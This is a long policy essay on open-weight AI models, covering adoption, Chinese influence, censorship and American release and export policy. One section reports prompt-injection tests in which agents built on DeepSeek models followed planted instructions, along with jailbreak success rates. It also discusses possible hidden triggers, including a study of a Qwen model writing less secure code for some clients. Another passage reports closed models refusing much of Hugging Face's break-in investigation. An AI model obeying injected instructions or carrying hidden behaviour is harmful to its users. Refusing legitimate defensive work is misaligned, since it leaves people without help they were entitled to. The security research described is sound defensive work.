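Many American firms don't use AI because they see no use for it. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 63% said it did not apply to what they did, according to the state's Department of Commerce. The next most common reasons were lack of knowledge and privacy or security, at 22% each. Only 7% mentioned cost.

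Free weights could help with cost, and running a model privately could help with privacy. At most 29% of the businesses named either reason, and the share may be lower because some could have named both. Some of those businesses would still have lacked the knowledge to use AI, and a small business without technical staff would have to hire someone to run the model or still hand its data to a host. North Carolina is only one state, but these answers suggest that the price of models is probably not the main barrier to adoption.

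Open weights might reach such businesses indirectly. A plumber who sees no use for a language model may well buy scheduling software that contains one, and a start-up can build that software more cheaply on a free model. EMARKETER's *Startups leaning on open, free AI determine the foundation for future products* reports that early-stage companies credited DeepSeek with speeding up their product development. This evidence is weak because it comes from remarks at industry events, but the mechanism is plausible. Surveys could easily miss it because the plumber may not know that the software uses AI.

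Skills matter too, as Ding's theory predicts. *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms* (Garbers and Gregory, 2026) found that European firms needed basic data skills to adopt AI at all, while specialist skills such as machine learning helped them take adoption further. An OECD working paper, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found that education, computing skills and earlier investment in digital technology helped firms adopt AI. Those advantages partly explained why adopters were more productive than other firms, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate AI's effect on productivity.

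Firms that adopt AI often use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed businesses' answers to a special set of U.S. Census Bureau questions, asked between November 2025 and early 2026. Of the businesses using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function (52%), while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Open weights may have most to offer in production, because a factory often needs a model trained on its own data, like the one the Chinese display maker BOE built. But the factory also needs engineers and well-organised data, and few American factories seem to have both.

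Even wide adoption has had little visible effect on productivity so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Those who used AI themselves did so for only an hour or two a week. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

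AI agents have improved a lot since that survey, so the next one may have different results. The survey also combined open and closed models. No one has shown that firms with open weights become more productive than similar firms that rent a closed model. That comparison would be the most useful evidence for anyone who wants to publish weights to promote growth.

### Adoption in the United States and China

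The latest Census Bureau figures show that 25.0% of American business establishments use AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share that expects to be using it within six months is only slightly higher, at 28.2%, but current use is 2.3 percentage points above what businesses predicted six months earlier. Use has risen fairly quickly from the 17% to 20% that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported for December 2025 to May 2026.

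This is the best measure of ordinary American firms because the bureau designed the survey to represent almost all businesses with employees. But only about one business in ten responded during the period that Bonney and colleagues studied, and the bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and then it began asking about any business function, which made the figures jump. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau explains on the form that this used to be called AI, but some owners may still reasonably answer no.

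Other sources give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares them with payments through Ramp, which handles business spending, and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Source | Period | What counts as adoption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg | Late 2026 | A business establishment uses AI | 25.0% |
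| Census Bureau, in Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | A firm uses AI, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | November 2025 | A person uses generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | A business in Ramp's data paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May to June 2026 | A respondent's organisation, in any of 97 countries, regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% |

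Most of the gap between survey figures comes from whom each survey counts and what it counts as using AI. Large firms adopt AI more often, so a survey that gives them more weight produces a higher figure. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five. Employees may also use chatbots that the owner doesn't know about. Comparing McKinsey's figure for one country with a Census-style figure for another could make either country look far ahead.

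In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan for using AI throughout industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. The plan sets adoption targets for AI devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It doesn't say clearly how officials will measure adoption. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could make a lot of progress toward the targets through phone sales, even if its small manufacturers changed little about how they work.

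The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the official internet statistics, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. That was two months before the plan, so the figure is a baseline for measuring progress. It also includes people who only chat with an AI at home. China processes 500 trillion tokens each day, by People's Daily's count, which is enormous use, but that total doesn't measure how many firms use AI. Neither number can sensibly be compared with the Census Bureau's 25%.

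Evidence about Chinese firms is older. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding cites a 2023 report in the Chinese technology press that many industrial companies did not really use large models. The models performed poorly on specialised tasks, adapting them was expensive, and companies couldn't tell which one was best. A Chinese ministry estimated a shortage of 5 million AI workers. Better free models have probably eased the performance and cost problems since then.

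It is therefore unclear which country's firms now use AI more. Open weights probably explain little of any difference, because firms in both countries can download the same models. American firms can also pay to use the best closed models, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer in China.

### American adoption with Chinese weights

American firms don't need American weights to adopt AI. Airbnb and DoorDash already use Chinese models, and the release that raised share prices in Zhao's study was Chinese. Prices also keep falling. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash, respectively a twentieth and a thirtieth of Moonshot's prices for Kimi K3. An official who cared only about how widely AI is used at home could let Chinese companies pay for the training and encourage American firms to use the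 results.

An American release would therefore add only firms that can't or won't use Chinese weights. Suppose 100 firms will adopt AI only if they can download a model, and 80 of them are happy with Kimi or Qwen. The American release would then add at most 20 firms, and fewer if some of those 20 are already satisfied with Amazon's Ergo or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Some firms have sound reasons to refuse Chinese models, but others misunderstand the risk. Nagle and Yue met organisations that feared foreign agents would intercept their requests even if they ran a Chinese model on their own machines. Correcting that mistake would cost a government far less than persuading a company to give away its best model.

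For firms that will use only American weights, the best open model is about six months behind the best closed one. How much this matters depends on the work. Demirer and colleagues found that even at the 90th percentile of use, customers chose models that scored well below the best available on tests, except in programming, where demand was close to the frontier. Adoption is therefore a better reason to publish capable, affordable American models than to publish the best one.

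Releasing American models' weights would do much more for American adoption than it does now if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. American firms could keep using the Chinese models they already have, but those would fall further behind closed models every month. Anyone who needed to run a newer model privately would have to wait for an American or other non-Chinese developer to release one.

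## Influence and dependence across borders

Ministries, universities and start-ups around the world download Kimi and Qwen for much the same reasons as American firms do. People in Washington worry that this gives China influence, but they use "influence" to mean at least three things. A country's models can be the default that developers build on. Its companies can sell the chips, cloud services and training needed to use a model. Or its government can get its way by threatening to cut off foreign users.

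The usual comparison is with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Chinese state lenders financed Huawei's customers on terms that no profit-seeking company could match. Huawei became the world's largest supplier and a leading owner of 5G patents, and its customers found the equipment very hard to remove. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks. The approved costs later reached $4.98 billion, and after six years the work is unfinished. The House Homeland Security Committee fears something worse with AI, because a model that a company has adapted and renamed is much harder to find than a radio on a mast.

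A downloaded model doesn't need its supplier, unlike a phone network, which needs spare parts and software from its supplier for years after it is built. China could therefore get many people to use its models and still have little power over those users.

### What developers build on

Qwen is the world's most popular base for other models, at least by the number of modified versions on Hugging Face. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, put the number at over 100,000 in March. By November it was more than 150,000, compared with 83,000 for Google's models, according to Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. These counts include many experiments that nobody uses, so they are better evidence of what developers try than of what hospitals and banks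 run.

Munga argues that African developers choose Qwen because they can afford, download and adapt it, not out of allegiance to China, and that they would choose an American model if it suited them better. In Uganda, for example, the developer of the multilingual model Sunflower built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train and needed less computing power to run. They also fitted on phones and could handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. This is only one developer, but it didn't need Alibaba's permission to switch, and its reasons had nothing to do with geopolitics.

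Figures from CAISI also suggest that practical considerations matter more than test rankings. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of the eight tests for which CAISI published scores in December 2025. Yet in its first month, people downloaded it less than 5% as often as they had downloaded gpt-oss, which comes from a much better-known company and runs on far cheaper hardware.

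Governments build on other people's weights too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 139 such projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty are language models, and developers have disclosed how they made 40 of those. They trained 17 from scratch, built 19 on an existing open-weight model, and used both approaches for 4. So more than half of the 40 depend at least partly on weights that someone else paid to train.

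Singapore is the best-known case. Its national AI programme makes SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, and one version uses Qwen. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Western startups, sovereign-AI projects such as Singapore’s Qwen-based SEA-LION variant*, objects that such projects import the Chinese state's views by default, just as critics say other projects import American ones. Sharma is less worried for now, because Southeast Asia's leading regional models deliberately use a mix of American and Chinese base models. A developer that can already work with both can drop either one fairly easily.

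### Chips, clouds and training courses

Sharma thinks the weights are only the start of China's plan, and that dependence will come from what Chinese companies sell alongside them. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model at the same time. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American companies run similar courses, but engineers who learn on Huawei's systems will probably find it easier to keep using them.

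Ethiopia shows why a government might accept such an offer and later regret part of it. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, offered $1.5 billion in state-backed credit for a national phone network, without asking Ethiopia to open up its economy, which Western lenders would have done. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. It was probably still better off with the network than without it.

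For model weights to have the same effect, they would have to work noticeably better with Chinese chips or clouds than with others. DeepSeek took a step in that direction in August 2025, when it released a model in an unusual number format that it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out this spring. If everyone used DeepSeek, buyers might eventually prefer the chips that run it best.

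That hasn't happened yet. Sharma says engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and that African national projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. When one of those projects runs Qwen on an American cloud, most of the money goes to an American company. Luong still warns that the United States could lose its ability to set technical standards along with its global user base. This is possible, but the closest thing to a common standard today is the request format that OpenAI, a closed American developer, designed for its own API. Programs that run open-weight models, including vLLM, commonly accept requests in that format.

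### Two action plans and a speech

The American and Chinese governments both want their countries' models to spread abroad, and in July 2025 they published action plans within days of each other. The American plan, whose title refers to winning a race, proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, cloud services, models and applications together. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) contrasted this with the previous administration's approach, which relied heavily on restricting chip exports.

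In a 2024 plan, China's Foreign Ministry promised to share open-weight models, expertise and digital infrastructure with developing countries (Osaji 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*). China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan then offered to help these countries build their own AI skills and infrastructure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai write that since then, global governance of AI has been moving from statements of principle to institutions, training and projects.

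Writing for RAND, an American research organisation, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) compare the 2025 plans in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*. Both plans call for open models, though in different ways and levels of detail. This was a change for the United States, which had relied on closed models. Daniels and Dohmen conclude that open models are becoming an important source of soft power, the ability to get what one wants by attraction instead of force or payment. To counter China's, they recommend more support for open models in the United States, changes to export controls, and incentives for companies to use permissive licences.

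Munga's evidence complicates the idea of soft power. If Ugandan developers use Qwen because it is cheap, they may think no better of China for it, just as few people admire a country for making their phone charger. But a government that gets useful technology from China and only restrictions from the United States may well decide that China is the better partner.

Xi Jinping was clearly trying to encourage that conclusion when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. The second phrase sounds like a reference to American export controls. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, now existed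 and had its headquarters in Shanghai. An analyst who was there told Fortune (2026) that "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology".

Xi's specific promises were modest. China will provide developing countries with a total of 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It will also develop AI cooperation centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. Xi offered no chips and did not commit China to publishing future models. He also insisted that AI must remain secure and under human control, which leaves his government room to restrict releases. According to CNAS (2026), his officials were already discussing limits on foreign access with developers, including a bar on public release.

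### The power to cut others off

A closed developer can cut off a whole country's access, but nobody can take back published weights. If Beijing banned all AI exports, a Kenyan hospital that had already downloaded Qwen could keep using it as before. CEPA reports that Amodei has described this permanence as one of the dangers of open weights, but it appeals strongly to a government that fears losing access.

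Many governments fear that another country, often the United States, could cut off their access to AI. In a February commentary, CNAS (2026) explained much of the enthusiasm for national AI projects as a hedge against Washington restricting access or using other countries' dependence as leverage. This makes it hard for the United States to get both wide adoption abroad and the power to withdraw access from the same model. Keeping a model closed preserves that power, but the more obvious the power is, the more reason foreigners have to build on something else.

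China keeps some leverage over people who use its published weights, though less than a closed developer has. Licences give it the least, because foreign courts might have to enforce them. Hardware gives much stronger leverage, and the United States currently has more of that leverage than China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Running a model requires chips, whichever country the model comes from. Countries using Chinese models therefore had as much reason as others to worry in January 2025, when the American government announced a rule that would have limited how much computing power developing countries could buy. It withdrew the rule that May.

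In 2025, Malaysia launched what it called a sovereign AI system, DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma describes the system as a thoroughly Chinese bundle and the retraction as a display of Washington's leverage. Nobody could have switched off DeepSeek's weights, but Malaysia gave way because it had other reasons to stay on good terms with the United States.

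#### If the releases stop

China's main leverage comes from the models it hasn't published yet. After an export ban, a hospital's copy of Qwen would gradually go out of date. Chinese authorities have so far allowed the major releases, but The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes from October's draft export rules that Beijing is making clear it could stop them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the same month, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and asks what it would mean for countries that want control of their own AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review the strongest ones before release and keep the most sensitive at home.

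How much a ban would hurt depends on the best alternative. By Raschka's December figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the closed frontier, and the best American open-weight model is about six months behind. A country that lost all future Chinese releases could switch to American ones and be about three months further behind than before, and the loss would stay that size as long as American companies kept publishing at the same pace. If they published nothing, the country would fall another month behind every month, and a Chinese threat to stop releasing models would be much more serious.

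An American release thus weakens China's leverage even over people who never download it. This is one of the better arguments for publishing American weights, because the American model only has to be good enough that Qwen users could switch to it, even if none of them do.

A ministry that switches would also have to fine-tune the new model on its own data and repeat its tests. The House committees say that replacing a model can take months, while Sharma thinks a ministry could currently retrain on an American model within the next quarter. Either is quick compared with removing Huawei's equipment. For some languages, the gap between the models may also be wider than three months. CNAS (2025) reported in December that Chinese open-weight models did better than American ones in a wide variety of languages, including some with relatively few speakers.

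### Censored answers

Influence could also come from the model itself, if millions of people ask it about the world and get answers that suit Beijing. Tests show that many Chinese models censor their answers. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The agency was not a neutral observer, since it published the result with a statement from the Commerce Secretary about American dominance, but academic researchers have found the same tendency. In a *PNAS Nexus* study that used 145 political questions, Chinese models refused to answer more often than models from elsewhere, gave shorter answers and made more mistakes.

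When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, the model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. If other models behave similarly, Chinese censorship will have the least effect in many of the places where China is trying to win friends. It could have more effect on Chinese speakers in Malaysia or Singapore.

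People with the weights can also remove much of the censorship. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a modified version of Qwen, reports that the original censored its answers to 98 of 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, while the modified version censored only 4. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that another language model did the grading and that nobody had repeated the test by 1 November. But grading errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large change. Further training can have a similar effect by accident. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it acknowledged them.

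Most people will never modify a model, and they may not know which one their app uses. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports over 3 billion downloads of Qwen. How much the censorship matters depends on what the model is used for. A model that denies a massacre does real harm as a history tutor, but the subject will probably never come up if the model is sorting invoices. Censorship is also much easier to demonstrate than its effect on anyone's opinion of China.

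Governments have published little about the newest models. In August, the congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the American action plan had called for it to study them. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but that the results languished inside the government. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute's first assessment devoted to a Chinese model, covers only hacking, so a foreign ministry would have trouble finding an official opinion on K3's political bias.

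### Security flaws and hidden behaviour

CAISI's 2025 tests also found that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. CAISI built agents on the models, gave each a task, and planted malicious instructions in the material the agent had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents based on leading American models. Some of the agents that obeyed sent phishing emails or stole passwords, all inside a simulation. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

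These weaknesses are well documented, at least for models over a year old. They don't give China any special power, because criminals elsewhere could exploit them just as easily. A company can also protect itself by limiting what an agent is allowed to do.

More alarmingly, a developer may have trained a model to behave badly only in certain circumstances. The closest thing to evidence is *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, a study by Hirundo, a company that evaluates and repairs open-weight models. Hirundo asked a small Qwen programming model to write the same web service many times, changing only the sentence that named the client, and then attacked each finished app with standard tools. When the client was an American defence contractor, 70% of the apps had a hole that one of the attacks could exploit, compared with 59% for a Chinese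 defence contractor. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any user read everyone else's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

Hirundo says it can't tell whether anyone intended this. Training data alone might give a model associations that make its code worse for some clients. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 in a small sample, so other tasks may show a smaller gap or none. The company also sells a remedy, and no one else has repeated the experiment. The result is still a good reason to check code from Qwen before using it, though checking would be wise anyway, since 59% of the apps were insecure even for the client that did best.

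No amount of testing can prove that a model contains no hidden trigger, because the tester doesn't know which words to try. This is also true of American models, although an American buyer has more reason to trust their makers and can sue them. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of China spying through a back door in Huawei's equipment, despite years of suspicion. Secret cases may exist. People also fear Chinese back doors in published model weights, but so far no one has found one.

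CNAS warned in December 2025 that wide use of Chinese AI would open new routes for "espionage, influence, and coercion". Espionage is much more plausible through a Chinese cloud service, which receives whatever its users type, than through downloaded weights. The weights send no data by themselves, but an agent that runs on them and has internet access could leak data if an attacker tricked it or its maker had trained it to.

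### How much popularity is worth

A sceptic can argue that even if Chinese models become the base for most of the world's open AI, they would bring China little money and less power than Huawei did. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, and closed models took nearly all the revenue on OpenRouter in 2025. The House committees themselves say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and need state support to survive.

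The history of Llama supports scepticism that supplying widely used open models gives a country leverage over others. In 2023 and 2024, when developers everywhere were building on Meta's models, the United States was in roughly the position that people now fear China will reach. It got no obvious concessions from China in return for helping Chinese developers, and developers left when better models appeared. Being the default brought Meta a good deal of goodwill, but it gave neither Meta nor the US government the power to compel anyone.

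Sharma would answer that Chinese companies have chips or cloud services to sell with their models, while Meta had neither to sell with Llama. Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since it released K3. Alibaba's cloud revenue from AI helps to justify spending about $17 billion a year on infrastructure. American companies could also lose a lot of business, because companies such as Google and Microsoft earn roughly half their revenue abroad, according to CNAS. But Anthropic doesn't lose a customer when an African start-up that couldn't have afforded Claude uses Qwen, and the start-up may run Qwen on an American cloud and pay an American company for it.

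Present evidence suggests the sceptic is mostly right about downloads, but could be wrong about the next few years. Sharma suggests watching whether Southeast Asian developers keep mixing American and Chinese base models. If they stop, and their tools and trained engineers come to depend on Chinese models, switching to other models will become hard, which it wasn't for the developer in Uganda. CFG, a European think tank, similarly argues that uncritical use of Chinese weights in Europe would replace one dependence with another.

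## Policies that share some models and withhold others

Since 2024 the American government has encouraged some releases of model weights and restricted some transfers, changing the mix as Chinese models improved. It has not tried to keep every model's weights private or pressed companies to publish their best models. Most current proposals also combine release and restriction.

### The American record since 2024

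In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised President Biden on whether to restrict the publication of model weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor published models and act if the risks grew. It wanted officials to consider a model's marginal risk, meaning the harm people could do with it that they couldn't already do with other tools. This policy favoured diffusion but left the government able to impose restrictions later. It could fail if officials noticed a danger only after a model was published, because published copies can't be recalled.

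The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American export control on weights, and covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Companies from 18 allied countries could hold such weights in those countries, but sending them almost anywhere else generally required a licence. Publishing weights did not require one, and the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model. A company would therefore have needed a licence to put its model in a guarded data centre in India, but not to publish it. The exemptions make more sense given that there is little point in controlling a model if people can already download a better one. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

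Two months later, the White House released its *2025 AI Action Plan*, which described open models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. Officials promised a supportive environment for these models but left the decision to publish "fundamentally up to the developer".

The government has since begun to produce open models itself. In May 2026 the Department of Energy chose Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, to supply models to its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). In August the Department of Energy (2026) launched a programme to make open-weight models for scientific research, and unveiled the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the start-up Arcee AI. The department explains that a laboratory may need to run a model on its own machines, adapt it to a specialised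 field and keep the same version for years, none of which an API customer can count on.

Kimi K3 revived a different argument, about whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that officials considered in 2025. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing them would effectively have cut off American access to their models. The other measures were to issue a public warning, to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches, and to use powers meant for protecting supply chains. Colleagues who wanted less regulation stopped all four, but some of those colleagues had left the government by the time K3 appeared.

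In the end, the administration supported open models but called covert, industrial-scale distillation theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that did it. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October.

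Officials were less sure what to do about testing. In early August the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models. The exemption seems to have resulted partly from a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of start-ups, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

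### The industry letter

On 24 July 2026, when a ban on Chinese models seemed possible, Nvidia's chief executive shared an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in his first post on X. The letter began with 25 companies' logos and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories define leadership as widespread use, writing that the United States wins by getting AI into "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". They argue that customers should pay for the best models only when a job requires them, and that open weights keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with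 shared data and testing tools, and ask it to avoid "premature restrictions".

Most of the signatories would make money from this. Nvidia and AMD sell chips. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the servers that open models run on, and DoorDash, which also signed, uses Chinese models. Their financial interest doesn't make their argument wrong, and because so many of them buy AI, they are probably right that cheap models are useful. But they are poor judges of what China gains, which they don't discuss in the letter.

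OpenAI's signature on the letter is harder to interpret. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as wary of open weights. OpenAI and Google signed three days later, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. Signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

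Anthropic didn't sign. The start-up investor Foundation Capital reports that the company issued its own statement, which opposed a ban on open weights but asked for chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. Such tests would be a bigger obstacle for developers that publish their weights than for Anthropic. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add monitoring or restrict who uses it, while a developer that planned to publish the weights may have to give up the release. This difference could be a good reason for the tests, but it also helps Anthropic's business.

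### Older, smaller and staged releases

The simplest compromise is to publish a model one generation behind the best, which is meant to preserve most of the lead while giving everyone else something useful. OpenAI did this in August 2025. It released gpt-oss, which it had approved partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones, and launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that this approach keeps the most capable models behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

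The compromise works only if an older model is good enough for ordinary work, which seems true of most work outside programming. The model must also be better than, or at least different from, what people can already download. If Chinese developers have published something stronger, the release will mainly attract people who refuse to use Chinese models. A fixed waiting period protects more of the lead when progress is faster.

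Governments could also require large laboratories to release small "analogs" of their best models, as Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. Each analog would be trained much like the laboratory's largest model and distilled from it, so that outside researchers could study safety on a model that is cheap to run. The proposal would spread skills more than it would spread powerful AI. However, a small model may lack the very abilities that make the large one dangerous. The policy could also weaken secrecy, because the more closely an analog reflects the large model's training, the more a rival could learn from it.

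Thinking Machines Lab, a company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, proposes to release the full model in stages, according to SmarterX. Customers would first use it through a monitored API, and the company would widen access, eventually to the weights, only as the evidence supports it. The company could then discover misuse while it can still withdraw the model. But people using an API can't retrain the model to remove its safeguards unless the developer lets them, so a year of monitoring that finds no misuse doesn't show what they would do with the weights.

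### Early access for defenders, hosted access for allies

A government can also keep the weights private and choose who may use the model first. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that in July 2026 the US government began to make some of these choices itself. ChinaTechNews.com reprinted the CNBC story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

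Early access lets defenders use a short lead to repair software, and the repairs remain useful after the lead ends. It works only if the right defenders have access and the lead lasts long enough for them to finish. Hugging Face, for example, had to use a Chinese open-weight model to investigate its July break-in because closed models refused much of the work. Publishing a repair reveals the flaw, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can turn such repairs into working attacks. The lead therefore has to last long enough for defenders to write the updates and for ordinary users to install them.

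Hosted access lets allies use American AI without receiving the weights. A Japanese bank or a Polish ministry can rent a model that runs in a data centre the United States trusts. The developer keeps its revenue, and the American government keeps some control. This suits officials who want American AI to spread among allies but want to keep it from China.

But an ally has to believe that the service will continue. If Washington decides which American companies may use the newest model, foreign customers can reasonably wonder when they will get access. They can guard against losing access by keeping a downloaded model in reserve, but the best one for that today is Chinese. China may also get some access through resellers, or steal the weights from whichever host has the worst security. A draft House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress,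 examine how well companies protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Paying companies to publish

Releasing a model can benefit the country even when it hurts the model's developer. Suppose publishing a model would cost its developer $300 million in sales. American customers would save $250 million of that and foreign customers the other $50 million. American firms would also earn $200 million from new uses of the model. The country would be $150 million better off, but the developer would refuse to publish unless somebody paid it about $300 million.

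That is the economic case for public funding, which also serves diffusion at home. But it assumes that officials know roughly what the developer would lose by publishing, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate the loss. Some money would go to companies that would have published anyway, such as Reflection, whose whole business is open models, although with public money it might publish a better one. A subsidised model that can't compete with Qwen may also go unused, as Llama's decline among scientists suggests.

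The government could also help companies find customers. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee in September, would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). Such help costs much less than a training run, but it can't do much for a company without a competitive model.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving companies legal protection instead of money. Competitors that share information can violate antitrust law, and company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact other laboratories directly about security, according to Just Security. Under the proposal, laboratories could cooperate against theft, distillation and other dangers without that legal risk. In return, they would publish capable models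 on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

The schedule is the best part of the idea, because a start-up choosing a model to build on wants to know that another will follow. The institute argues that American releases are too irregular to plan around, and Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute also wants a dependable schedule. The safe harbour appeals to governments too, because it costs almost nothing.

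But the policy works only if the laboratories want legal protection enough to give up sales for it. A company could claim the protection and publish the weakest model that counts as "capable". It would be sensible for officials to clarify the antitrust rules for security work anyway, but the laboratories would then have little to gain from the deal. Regular meetings between the few leading developers could also make it easier for them to agree on prices.

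The Manhattan Institute notes that laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation. Public money would compensate them for that risk, and the safe harbour would let them defend against distillation together. Neither policy would help much if the published model gave a Chinese laboratory most of what it wanted.

### Limits on Chinese models

Restricting Chinese models doesn't directly slow Chinese research, and in the short run it makes AI more expensive for American firms. Supporters mainly want to prevent security failures and dependence on Chinese models, and to bring customers to American model publishers. They assume that American models can replace the Chinese ones now or will soon be able to.

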